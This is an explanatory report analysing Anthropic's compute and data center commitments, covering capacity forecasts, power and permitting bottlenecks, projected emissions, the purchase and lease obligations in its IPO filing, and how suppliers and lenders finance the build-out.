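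Amazon's $2 billion figure divides a minimum dollar amount by a maximum capacity, so it isn't a price. A realistic price for long-term cloud capacity is around $10 billion per gigawatt per year. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* (2025) reaches about that rate in one reading of Anthropic's October 2025 deal with Google, at $12 billion a year for 1.2 GW of total power. A separate estimate for River Bend, which Parekh credits to Christian Okoye of Occam Edge, is roughly $200 million a month for 245 megawatts, or also about $10 billion per gigawatt per year.

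At that price, $100 billion would rent 1 GW from Amazon for ten years. Renting all 5 GW for the decade would cost $500 billion, nearly as much as the September total. The actual cost would be lower because Amazon will add the capacity gradually, but using everything these deals allow could easily cost more than $517 billion.

### How fast the capacity should arrive

In October 2026, Parekh published a chart of Anthropic's capacity by year, using numbers from Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction. The 2025 figure matches an estimate in a memo that OpenAI sent to its investors in April. The memo also included forecasts for the next two years, and Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes those forecasts.

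| Year | Measured AI | OpenAI's memo |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 2026 | 5 GW | 3 to 4 GW |
| 2027 | 9.5 GW | 7 to 8 GW |
| 2028 | Over 15 GW | No figure |

Measured AI may have taken its starting point from the memo, directly or through press reports. If so, the two sources don't confirm each other.

OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI argued in the memo that its larger supply of compute gave it a lasting lead, as Quartz (2026) reported. It also made its forecasts before Anthropic signed with SpaceX in May, so the figure for 2026 was likely too low.

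Epoch uses the memo's 1.4 GW for 2025 as well, but allows for bias and gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Its other evidence is only partly independent of suppliers' and rivals' claims. Epoch estimates that New Carlisle alone had more than 0.6 GW of IT power in late 2025, and Anthropic was also renting TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so a total above 1 GW is plausible.

Anthropic's spending suggests it had less capacity than the memo estimates. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI paid, but the memo puts its capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per gigawatt because it uses so many TPUs and Trainium chips.

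Epoch AI converts the power estimate into computing speed by counting all the chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an older GPU. It estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s and OpenAI had 1.74 million. OpenAI's lead is somewhat larger by this measure than in gigawatts, because Trainium2 does less work per watt than Nvidia's newer chips.

The forecast of 5 GW for 2026 looks a little high. Anthropic started from 1.4 GW and expected nearly 1 GW more from Amazon and somewhat over 1 GW from Google during the year. SpaceX could add about 1.1 GW, assuming the June price per GPU. Together these come to about 4.5 GW, if everything arrives by the end of December. The first Fluidstack sites and the Microsoft contract could supply some of the remaining half gigawatt.

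Judging by its spending, Anthropic was probably still well short of 5 GW in the third quarter. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute and $4.9 billion on other compute and infrastructure. If the short-term compute cost as much per gigawatt as in SpaceX's June terms, and the rest cost $10 billion per gigawatt a year, Anthropic used about 2.6 GW on average. If the rest cost $7 billion per gigawatt a year, it used about 3.4 GW. Reaching 5 GW by the end of December would take a very large increase in a few months, so about 4 GW seems more likely.

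The forecast for 2028 is harder to believe, because suppliers would have to deliver nearly everything in the September tally within about two years. Anthropic's filing offers some support for it. According to Global Data Center Hub, the leases Anthropic had signed by June 30 that had not yet started will begin between 2026 and 2028. But a lease can begin when only the first part of a site is ready. Amazon hasn't given a date for all 5 GW, and the Better Data Center Project could match only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of Anthropic's contracts to specific places in the United States. TeraWulf needs over a year from signing to deliver the first part of Hawesville, which already had a substation. Suppliers that haven't started on a site by early 2027 will probably miss 2028 for much of the capacity.

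### What holds up a data center

Getting electricity is usually the slowest part of bringing a data center into operation. Before a utility connects a customer that uses hundreds of megawatts, it has to study the effect on the grid and often build new lines and substations. In much of the United States, the wait is years long. SemiAnalysis argues that the shortage of grid power is pushing new buyers to generate power on site.

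Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation, according to SemiAnalysis. Anthropic has also ordered 300 to 500 MW of gas engines from Enchanted Rock, or 600 to 1,000 engines at half a megawatt each. The Better Data Center Project cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic bought commitments for another 1.7 GW of heavy-duty gas generators for $3.4 billion.

Small engines are an inefficient way to make electricity, but a company can get them sooner than a large power plant. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, reports that where demand outpaces the supply of power, companies across the industry delay projects, buy directly from private producers or install many small gas generators. Turbines may be getting easier to find, since SemiAnalysis reports that availability on the secondary market has surged. On-site plants still need a gas supply and,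 in most places, an air pollution permit.

A data center can sometimes get a grid connection earlier by agreeing to switch off for a few hours a year when electricity demand peaks. That would work better for some training work, which can pause and resume, than for answering customers' requests.

Transformers are another bottleneck. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and a finished data hall can't open without them. Suppliers are trying to shorten the rest of the work. Vertiv, for example, assembles its power and cooling equipment with batteries and fire protection before shipping, which its chief executive says typically halves installation time.

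The chips can be late too. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. If those companies fall behind, chipmakers can't finish their processors. Anthropic uses four families of chips, but this gives it only limited protection from a memory shortage because all four need the same kind of memory.

Local opposition has also become a serious obstacle. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 45 US projects worth $68 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The count includes delayed projects, so much of that capacity may still open.

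### The pause in Queensland

Anthropic signed its first Australian lease in September 2026, at a planned campus on 725 hectares of farmland about 250 kilometers west of Brisbane. The developer, Zerra DC of Singapore, wants to construct four buildings for about A$32 billion and open them in stages from 2027. On November 30, Reuters reported that the state government had told the local council to wait 60 business days before deciding on the application (Constantin, 2026, *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*).

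The project had received federal environmental clearance six days earlier. But of 627 submissions to the council, 625 objected or asked for a delay, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026). One objector, a unit of Shell, wanted the council to hold the project until Shell's gas operations had protection.

Queensland is using the pause to finish its rules for judging how data centers affect electricity, water and local communities. The new rules would also move approval from councils to the state and require developers to show community support. With so many objections on record, showing that support could be a bigger problem than the pause.

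Sixty business days is twelve weeks, so the council can't decide before late February 2027. The state may take over the application, which could add time. That leaves little chance of opening the first building in 2027. Anthropic and the developer said in a joint statement that they were confident they could keep working with the state.

The site also shows how uncertain a gigawatt figure can be. Reuters gives a computing load of 1.44 GW, while an Australian trade publication gives a maximum power demand of 3.24 GW. The second figure is more than twice the first, a gap that cooling can't explain. It may include later expansion or spare capacity, but Voltgrid News found no explanation in either report. Even the smaller figure is close to the 1.6 GW total for all of Australia's working data centers.

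A list of Anthropic's signed leases would include this site, even though none of its capacity is running and the developer doesn't have permission to build it.

### Carbon emissions in 2028

The Better Data Center Project used Anthropic's contracts to estimate the carbon dioxide emissions that the company's US data centers will cause in 2028. Its study, published on November 16, 2026, gives a middle estimate of 32 million metric tons, with a range of 17 to 38 million.

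KIberblick's *Anthropics KI-Strom kommt 2028 fast nur aus Gas* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's known contracts, collected from securities filings, announcements by partners such as Amazon and SpaceX, and press reports. The analysis takes its 15 GW total from The Information, so that figure doesn't independently confirm the September tally. It then examines the 5.9 to 9.6 GW that could be matched to US sites.

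For each site, the researchers worked out which power plants would supply the extra electricity. Some sites will have their own gas generators, totaling about 2.5 GW. Others will draw on new gas plants connected to the grid, or on existing plants that produce more when demand rises. The researchers concluded that gas would supply 87% of the power and coal 11%, resulting in emissions of 1,033 to 1,076 pounds per megawatt-hour.

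At that rate, 32 million tons corresponds to about 67 million megawatt-hours, or a constant draw of 7.6 GW. That is about 80% of the upper figure for capacity at known sites.

The amount of electricity affects the estimate most. Uncertainty about cooling and how hard the chips will run accounts for the estimate's wide range. The estimate also depends on the sites being open in 2028. If a quarter of the capacity opened a year late, the middle estimate for 2028 would fall to about 24 million tons.

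The choice of which power plants to count has a slightly larger effect than a delay of that size. The researchers count marginal generation, which comes from plants that produce more because Anthropic uses more. Existing wind and solar farms sell all the power they can, so they can't produce more for a new data center. Using the average emissions of the US grid instead, 767 pounds per megawatt-hour, would reduce the estimate to about 23 million tons.

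Marginal generation is the better measure of what a new data center adds in its first years. It becomes less reliable over longer periods because higher demand encourages companies to build new plants, including wind and solar. The study applies it only to the near term.

The researchers also report that Anthropic's power will be 35% more carbon-intensive than the US average, and attribute this to its choice of sites. Some of the gap comes from their method, which compares marginal power at Anthropic's sites with average power for the country. Marginal power is dirtier than average power on most American grids. But the on-site generators also raise the figure, because about 80% of their capacity uses simple turbines and engines, which burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than a modern gas plant.

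According to the study, Anthropic's emissions could exceed those of Google, Microsoft and Meta combined, which came to about 33 million tons from purchased electricity in their latest reports. The middle estimate for Anthropic is slightly below that. The comparison also needs care because those companies report average grid emissions for a past year, their own data centers are growing, and some of Anthropic's emissions may also appear in its cloud suppliers' reports.

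Estimates of the whole industry's emissions vary widely. LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) reports Harvard researchers' estimate that the 400 largest US data centers emit more in a year than Denmark. The climate journalist Emily Atkin gives their total as 31 million tons and calls it a massive undercount because companies disclose so little. The Better Data Center Project puts emissions from all US data centers at 105 million tons in 2024. Anthropic's 32 million tons would double the 31 million total but add only 30% to the 105 million total.

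Anthropic hasn't disputed the general picture. It says much of its new power will come from natural gas because gas is available quickly and gas plants can adjust to demand. It also says it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar. Its only public renewable commitments so far are in Norway and Canada, which don't reduce the US estimate. Contracts that led developers to build new wind or solar farms in the United States would reduce it.

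## How much of the money Anthropic must pay

The September tally was the most Anthropic could spend on the deals it included. The $900.9 billion in Anthropic's filing is much larger, even though it seems to consist mainly of money that Anthropic will owe if its suppliers deliver. Anthropic will spend more than that if it uses more capacity than it has promised to pay for.

About $437 billion is especially hard to avoid paying, because Anthropic owes it to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom under contracts it can't cancel just because it needs less compute. It has probably paid a small part of this already, since the Google and Amazon contracts began in the spring of 2026.

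### Five kinds of promise

News reports tend to call any large compute deal a commitment. Suppose a company signs five contracts worth $10 billion each, then finds that it needs no compute at all. What it owes depends on the kind of promise it made:

- **A ceiling.** The $10 billion is the most the contract can cost. The company owes nothing unless the contract also sets a minimum.
- **A minimum commitment.** The company owes the full $10 billion even if it never uses a server.
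- **A contract that either side can cancel on notice.** The company pays until the notice period ends. On a five-year contract with 90 days' notice, that is about $500 million.
- **A lease not yet commenced.** The company pays nothing until the landlord hands over the building or equipment. It then owes rent for the whole term.
- **An estimate that depends on delivery.** The company has to pay for what the supplier delivers under the contract, which could cost more or less than $10 billion.

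One contract can combine several of these. The SpaceX agreements have a ceiling of $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Nscale's contract has a ceiling of about $44.6 billion, and 每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays only as it receives and accepts the capacity. The same is true of Anthropic's agreements with Lambda, which total about $41.3 billion. That total is $6.4 billion more than the large Lambda contract, so the second, smaller contract probably exists.

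### Where each promise appears in the accounts

| Kind of promise | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX | The text describing the contract |
| Minimum commitment | At least $110.0 billion with Amazon | The table of contractual commitments |
| Cancelable on notice | SpaceX from early 2027 | The text, with probably only the fixed part in the table |
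| Lease not yet commenced | The building in Hawesville | The notes to the accounts, then the balance sheet |
| Estimate that depends on delivery | TPUs for 2028 to 2031 | The text only |

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular day. Anthropic's promise to buy cloud services in 2030 isn't on it, because the supplier hasn't provided those services yet. When Anthropic uses the servers, it records an expense, and any unpaid bill becomes a liability. Until then, the promise appears only in the notes and tables that accompany the accounts.

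Leases go on the balance sheet when they begin. Anthropic signed the Hawesville lease in July 2026, but it won't record the liability until TeraWulf starts handing over the building in 2027. The liability will be much smaller than the $19 billion of rent, because accountants discount payments that are due far in the future. At a discount rate of 9%, for example, $19 billion paid in equal yearly amounts over 20 years would be recorded as about $8.7 billion. Anthropic will also record an asset for its right to use the building.

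The balance sheet therefore leaves out most of what Anthropic has promised to pay. Anthropic's debt is $6.2 billion, less than 1% of its purchase and lease obligations, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The European Central Bank has estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments off their balance sheets in the second quarter of 2026. The bank noted that such commitments can affect a company much as debt does, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

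A borrower has already received the money it must repay, but Anthropic hasn't received most of the compute. If a supplier never delivers some of it, Anthropic generally won't have to pay for that part.

### The minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
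| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Sean calculated the yearly averages, assuming equal spending each year. Sean says the Microsoft period ends in June 2033, but Zinner and 每经网 say May.

Anthropic owes these amounts "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing Zinner quotes. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, it must pay any shortfall. For example, if it used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion.

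The effect of a shortfall clause depends on how often the companies check spending. If Google checks only at the end of the contract, Anthropic can make up for a slow start by spending more later. With yearly checks, one slow year could cost Anthropic money even if its total spending passes the minimum.

Zinner notes that the shortfall payments are subject to adjustments and exceptions. Some of these presumably deal with late delivery, since otherwise Google could fail to supply servers and then charge Anthropic for not using them.

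Anthropic can end any of the three contracts early only if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. A breach is material when it deprives the customer of much of what the contract promised. The supplier normally gets a chance to fix it, so a data hall that opens a few weeks late probably wouldn't be enough. Anthropic couldn't end a contract because demand for Claude fell or because another cloud company made a cheaper offer.

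Microsoft supplies the capacity in blocks, and its contract also lets Anthropic cancel a block that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Anthropic still has to pay for the others.

Anthropic could also try to renegotiate. A supplier might let it give up some capacity if compute were still scarce, because another customer would take the servers. But Anthropic would most want to get out of a contract during a glut, when the supplier would have little reason to agree.

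So far, the minimums for Google and Microsoft have risen, while Amazon's has stayed at $110.0 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story about the confidential draft of the prospectus, gives $111.1 billion for Google. That rose to $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion a week later. Microsoft's minimum rose from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion in October.

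Broadcom's equipment leases are almost as binding, since neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults. 每经网 puts the rent at $161.2 billion, excluding interest, while other reports gave only $125.2 billion. The extra $36 billion is more likely to be the lease on the first gigawatt of TPUs than interest, which 每经网's figure leaves out. That would also fit 每经网's report that some of the leased capacity came online in 2026.

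### Why the totals kept changing

| Published in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 6 | Up to $517 billion | Deals known to the press, at reported prices |
| September 29 | At least $518 billion | Six partners in the confidential draft |
| October 26 | $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of agreements plus the estimate for later TPUs |
| October 26 | As much as $750 billion | A wider count that includes chip leases |
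| October 28 | Roughly $800 billion | Probably the named deals plus the estimate for later TPUs |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

The Information's $517 billion is close to the draft's $518 billion only by coincidence, since the two totals cover different sets of suppliers. The draft total is the sum of these amounts:

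- $161.2 billion for Broadcom
- $111.1 billion for Google
- $110.0 billion for Amazon
- $84.5 billion for SpaceX
- $31.4 billion for Microsoft
- $20 billion for AMD

According to the draft, about 80% of the $518 billion is non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for $413.7 billion, almost exactly 80%, which leaves SpaceX and AMD as the more flexible part. "At least $518 billion" is misleading because the SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic could spend less on these six partners if it canceled the SpaceX agreements early.

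By October 26, the amounts for the same six partners had grown to about $571 billion. Adding the Nscale and Lambda deals brings the total for named deals in the public filing to $657 billion. The filing also describes a later purchase of TPU capacity for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, which raises the total to between $782 billion and $807 billion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, probably arrived at roughly $800 billion this way. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gives the same figure in the headline as the value of Anthropic's "TPU and GPU contracts". That description is too narrow, because much of Amazon's $110 billion is for Trainium chips, which are neither TPUs nor GPUs.

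Herrera and Kahn's $750 billion figure is harder to trace. The deals with the draft's six partners, up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, and up to $150 billion of deals then in negotiation would total $754 billion. Parekh had used the $750 billion figure earlier in October, when only the draft was known.

Anthropic first gave its own total, $900.9 billion, on November 2. Rijo describes it as purchase commitments and leases signed by September 30 or later, almost all for compute and infrastructure. It covers every supplier, including landlords that the October filing didn't name. The same total was still in the final prospectus when Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19.

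### The $417 billion deal that Anthropic didn't sign

At the end of December 31, 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to its accounts. Global Data Center Hub reports the same figures from the same filing. Forlini writes in Fortune that Anthropic signed a $417 billion compute deal with various providers that day, but the accounts contradict this, since the commitments and leases total $104.8 billion, about a quarter of that amount.

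The dates of the large contracts don't fit either. Anthropic signed with Microsoft in November 2025, Google in March 2026 and Amazon in April 2026.

Anthropic's last audited accounts closed on December 31, 2025, so Forlini probably mistook that date for a signing date. Notes to annual accounts usually list important agreements that a company signed after the accounts closed, and the $417 billion may be the total of such a list. That total is plausible, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started grew by $482 billion in the first half of 2026.

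Forlini got the $542 billion to $567 billion total by adding the TPU estimate to the $417 billion. If the $417 billion covers only agreements from part of 2026, the total also leaves out older and newer agreements.

### How the obligations grew during 2026

| Obligation | December 31, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | $54.6 billion | $265.6 billion |
| Leases not yet commenced | $50.2 billion | $321.4 billion |
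| Sum | $104.8 billion | $587.0 billion |

Anthropic's obligations grew more than fivefold in six months. The three big cloud contracts account for most of the rise in purchase commitments. Their minimums in the confidential draft add up to $252.5 billion, or 95% of the June figure.

This leaves only about $13 billion for all other purchases. The SpaceX agreement was worth up to $45 billion at the time, so Anthropic can't have counted it in full unless Google's minimum was much lower in June than in the draft. Anthropic more likely counted only the months it couldn't cancel. Global Data Center Hub's description of the commitments as "fixed or minimum" also suggests this. If Anthropic used the same method in November, the $900.9 billion includes only a small part of the $120.5 billion SpaceX ceiling.

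Broadcom's equipment could make up about half of the $321.4 billion of leases if Anthropic had signed for all of it by the end of June. The rest would be mostly data centers, with some other equipment.

After June 30, new and amended agreements added about $245 billion of minimum obligations. Known deals account for about three-quarters of that. Deals with Nscale, Lambda, AMD, TeraWulf, Riot, Volta, Akamai and Rum Group total about $169 billion at their reported prices, and obligations to Google and Microsoft rose by about $17 billion between the draft and the October filing. New data center leases without published prices, such as Anthropic's lease in Queensland, could easily make up the rest.

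Adding the $245 billion to the June figures gives $832 billion, fairly close to the $895.4 billion in the first amendment. But Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures can't be added together because they overlap. For example, a cloud contract can contain a lease if it gives Anthropic control of particular servers. The November total also includes some deals from October, and Anthropic had paid some of its June obligations by then.

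A large part of the final total still doesn't match any published deal. The latest figures for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, Nscale, Lambda and AMD come to about $543 billion. SpaceX would add around $20 billion if Anthropic counts only the part of the deal it can't cancel. The smaller suppliers add about $70 billion, including $6.8 billion for CoreWeave. That leaves nearly $270 billion unmatched.

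Most of this is probably for data centers and power under 20-year agreements. At the rent Anthropic will pay in Hawesville, $270 billion would lease more than 5 GW of buildings, although some of the money must be for power. The data centers that landlords have announced for Anthropic's own chips can hold only about 2 GW. So Anthropic has probably leased much more space than the public deals show, which would help explain where it plans to put the chips it has ordered.

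### The TPUs for 2028 to 2031

The agreement for $125 billion to $150 billion of additional TPU capacity is the hardest to classify. Anthropic has committed to buy the capacity, but the price depends on how much the providers deliver and how they deploy it, and some of the purchase depends on conditions that the companies have yet to meet. The filing doesn't give a minimum amount that Anthropic must pay.

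Where the chips are housed could change the price a good deal. If Google houses them, its price would probably include the building, electricity and staff. If Anthropic houses them in a data center it leases, it would pay for those separately, and some of that cost may already be in the $900.9 billion.

Anthropic was probably still negotiating this agreement when it wrote the confidential draft. In his report on that draft, Parekh mentioned up to $150 billion of unsigned compute deals, the same amount as the top of the TPU estimate.

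There is strong evidence that the final total leaves out the TPU estimate. Zinner reports that Anthropic kept the estimate out of its table of commitments in the October filing, and Sean reports the same for the first amendment. The total rose by only $5.5 billion between the first amendment and the second, so Anthropic can't have added the estimate in the second.

It probably wasn't in the $895.4 billion from the start, even if Anthropic calculated that total separately from the table. Anthropic gave the total to the nearest $100 million, which would make little sense if it included an estimate with a range of $25 billion. It doesn't fit in the $245 billion of obligations added after June either, because the known deals account for about $186 billion of that.

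Including the TPU estimate would bring Anthropic's obligations to between $1.026 trillion and $1.051 trillion. This range better reflects what Anthropic expects to spend, since it has agreed to buy the chips and presumably wants them. The $900.9 billion total is closer to what it must pay whatever happens, though it would owe that much only if its suppliers deliver.

### When the payments are due

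Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $451.6 billion appears to include the $70.7 billion.

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
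| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's payments will be largest between late 2027 and 2030, when most of the new data centers should be open and it will be paying for buildings, chips and cloud services at once. The average of $117 billion a year is about three times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

The $70.7 billion for the first year may understate actual spending. If Anthropic keeps the SpaceX capacity all year, it will pay SpaceX about $35 billion. The minimums with the three big cloud companies average another $34 billion a year. Together these would leave almost none of the $70.7 billion for Broadcom's chips, which have already started to arrive. Either the cloud payments start well below their average, or Anthropic counted SpaceX only up to the earliest date it could leave. In the second case,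 staying with SpaceX all year would raise the total around $15 billion above the $70.7 billion.

The first amendment had a very similar schedule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) lists $69.8 billion due in the first year and $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030. Most of the $5.5 billion that Anthropic added eight days later is therefore due before 2031.

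Anthropic's required payments average $30 billion a year from 2031, but they fall steeply over that period. The Microsoft and Google minimums end in 2033 and the Amazon minimum in 2036. If Anthropic spends evenly, these three contracts account for about $118 billion of the $449.3 billion. The last years of the Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda contracts could add roughly $90 billion, nearly all of it by 2034.

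After April 2036, Anthropic will owe little under its current agreements except rent and power for its long-term data centers. To keep using those buildings, it will need to lease new chips, which the $900.9 billion does not include.

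## How suppliers and lenders finance the build-out

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, more than 600 times that amount. Other companies have to pay for the buildings and chips before Anthropic can rent them, and they borrow much of the money.

The suppliers' lenders are relying on Anthropic's rent. Global Data Center Hub compares Anthropic to a chain of stores that signs a 20-year lease in an unbuilt shopping mall. The developer uses the lease to get a construction loan from a bank. The chain has borrowed nothing, but the bank depends on it to keep paying rent.

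Anthropic lacks the decades of accounts that an established company can show a bank. It had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced its $50 billion Fluidstack project in November 2025, according to Epoch AI. Semafor noted that it also had no credit rating when lenders arranged its first large chip loan. Broadcom, Google and other suppliers have agreed to take on some of the risk because they earn more when Anthropic gets more compute.

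### Four kinds of support

Vendor financing is money or credit that a supplier gives a customer to help it buy from that supplier. Anthropic's suppliers provide it in several forms, often alongside loans from outside investors.

| Form | Who provides the cash | Who loses if Anthropic can't pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | The supplier, in exchange for shares | The supplier, as its shares lose value | Google's $10.0 billion of Anthropic stock |
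| Credit line | Nobody at first, because the supplier lets Anthropic pay later | The supplier | Broadcom's $42 billion for chip rent |
| Guarantee | Outside lenders | The supplier, up to a limit | Google's backing of Fluidstack's rent |
| Special purpose vehicle | Outside lenders and a few owners | The owners and lenders, except where a supplier has given a guarantee | The company that owns Anthropic's first leased TPUs |

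A special purpose vehicle is a company that exists for a single transaction, such as buying chips and leasing them out. Anthropic's largest chip deals combine such a vehicle with a guarantee.

Anthropic never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, although its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company. It must pay the rent that supports the loans and repay any credit it takes from Broadcom.

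### Shares for Google, Amazon and the chipmakers

Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030, Zinner reports. The additional money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on conditions in some of its compute agreements with third parties. Google can delay part of the funding if revenue falls short of the targets in the contract. Anthropic says it has exceeded those targets, but the companies blacked them out in the public version of the contract, according to Rijo.

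Anthropic hadn't drawn any of the $20 billion by June 30. Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the IPO (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Exercising the option would reduce the later funding by up to the same amount, so Google would mostly be providing the same money earlier.

Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of the same shares under an April agreement. It will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic's compute capacity from Amazon reaches agreed milestones. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report that this facility expires 30 months after Anthropic goes public, which means May 2029.

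Amazon had already invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. About $6.2 billion of older notes haven't converted, because converting them would have taken Amazon above its ownership limit. Anthropic's total debt is also $6.2 billion, so it seems to consist almost entirely of these notes. They carry no interest, and when they fall due, Amazon can take cash or deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

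Amazon's stake in Anthropic is limited to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, though each company can waive its own limit. The limits don't stop the funding, because any money that can't become shares stays with Anthropic as an interest-free loan.

EconoTimes puts Amazon's total investment at $18 billion, $5 billion more than the older notes and the April purchase combined. Amazon may already have paid the first $5 billion of its conditional funding.

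Several chip companies have also bought shares or agreed to buy them:

- Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion between them, according to Converge Digest.
- AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion as part of its deal to supply up to 2 GW of GPUs, as *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports.
- Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory chips, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026. Augment adds that the round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. This is probably the same $15 billion that Google and Amazon paid for their preferred shares.

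These suppliers have invested or offered at most about $78 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations. Their guarantees and credit bring in much more than the $78 billion. That figure excludes the memory companies, whose individual shares of the round aren't public.

### The company that owns the first TPUs

In June 2026, Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone launched the AI XPV Platform to finance chips for AI companies. Apollo (2026) announced a first transaction of $35 billion for more than 1 GW of capacity at Fluidstack's sites. It works like this:

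1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years.
2. Funds managed by Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, commit to lend $34.5 billion to a special purpose vehicle. The vehicle's owners add about $800 million.
3. The vehicle buys racks of TPUs as they become available. Lenders release money for each batch, so they never lend much more than the value of the equipment delivered so far.
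4. The vehicle leases the racks to Anthropic and uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers part of the lenders' losses.

The chips are more likely to be Google's TPUs than a separate design. Epoch AI and Cape Fear Advisors both identify them as TPUs, Broadcom helps design the TPU, and Augment describes the same financing as a purchase of Google's chips. Broadcom calls the chips XPUs, its general name for custom AI chips, and Converge Digest concluded that they were separate from TPUs.

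The lenders belong to three groups, which take different amounts of risk.

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | One percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

The B investors charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats that amount as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, since the A2 investors also accept a lower rate in exchange for earlier repayment.

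### Who would lose if Anthropic stopped paying

After a default, Broadcom's main choices would be to take over the lease, presumably to find another user for the chips, or to arrange a sale of the chips. Money from a sale would go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom would cover any shortfall for them. The B investors would get only what was left after the A1 and A2 notes were fully repaid.

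For example, suppose Anthropic defaulted just after the last delivery, before repaying any of the debt. The table excludes unpaid interest and the cost of the sale.

| Sale price of the chips | Broadcom pays | B investors lose | Owners lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | Nothing | $1.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $5 billion | $25 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

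The A1 and A2 investors lose nothing in any of these cases. They could lose money if the chips were nearly worthless or if Broadcom couldn't pay. Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion in its June quarterly report, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. This is $1 billion less than the guaranteed notes, perhaps because Broadcom expects Anthropic to have repaid some of the debt before the last chips arrive.

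Nobody knows what used TPUs would sell for, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that none of the companies involved has filed an estimate. Almost any cloud company could buy a used Nvidia GPU, but Google is the main company running TPUs on a large scale, and few others have the software and networks to use a gigawatt of them.

Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying if demand for AI fell sharply, which would also lower the price of used chips. Broadcom would then owe the most on its guarantee just as its own chip sales were shrinking. In a securities filing in April, Broadcom said that use of the TPU capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success."

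Anthropic would lose the use of more than a gigawatt of chips. The vehicle could presumably still claim unpaid rent from Anthropic, but it would have to compete with the company's other creditors.

### A second deal and a plan for 20 gigawatts

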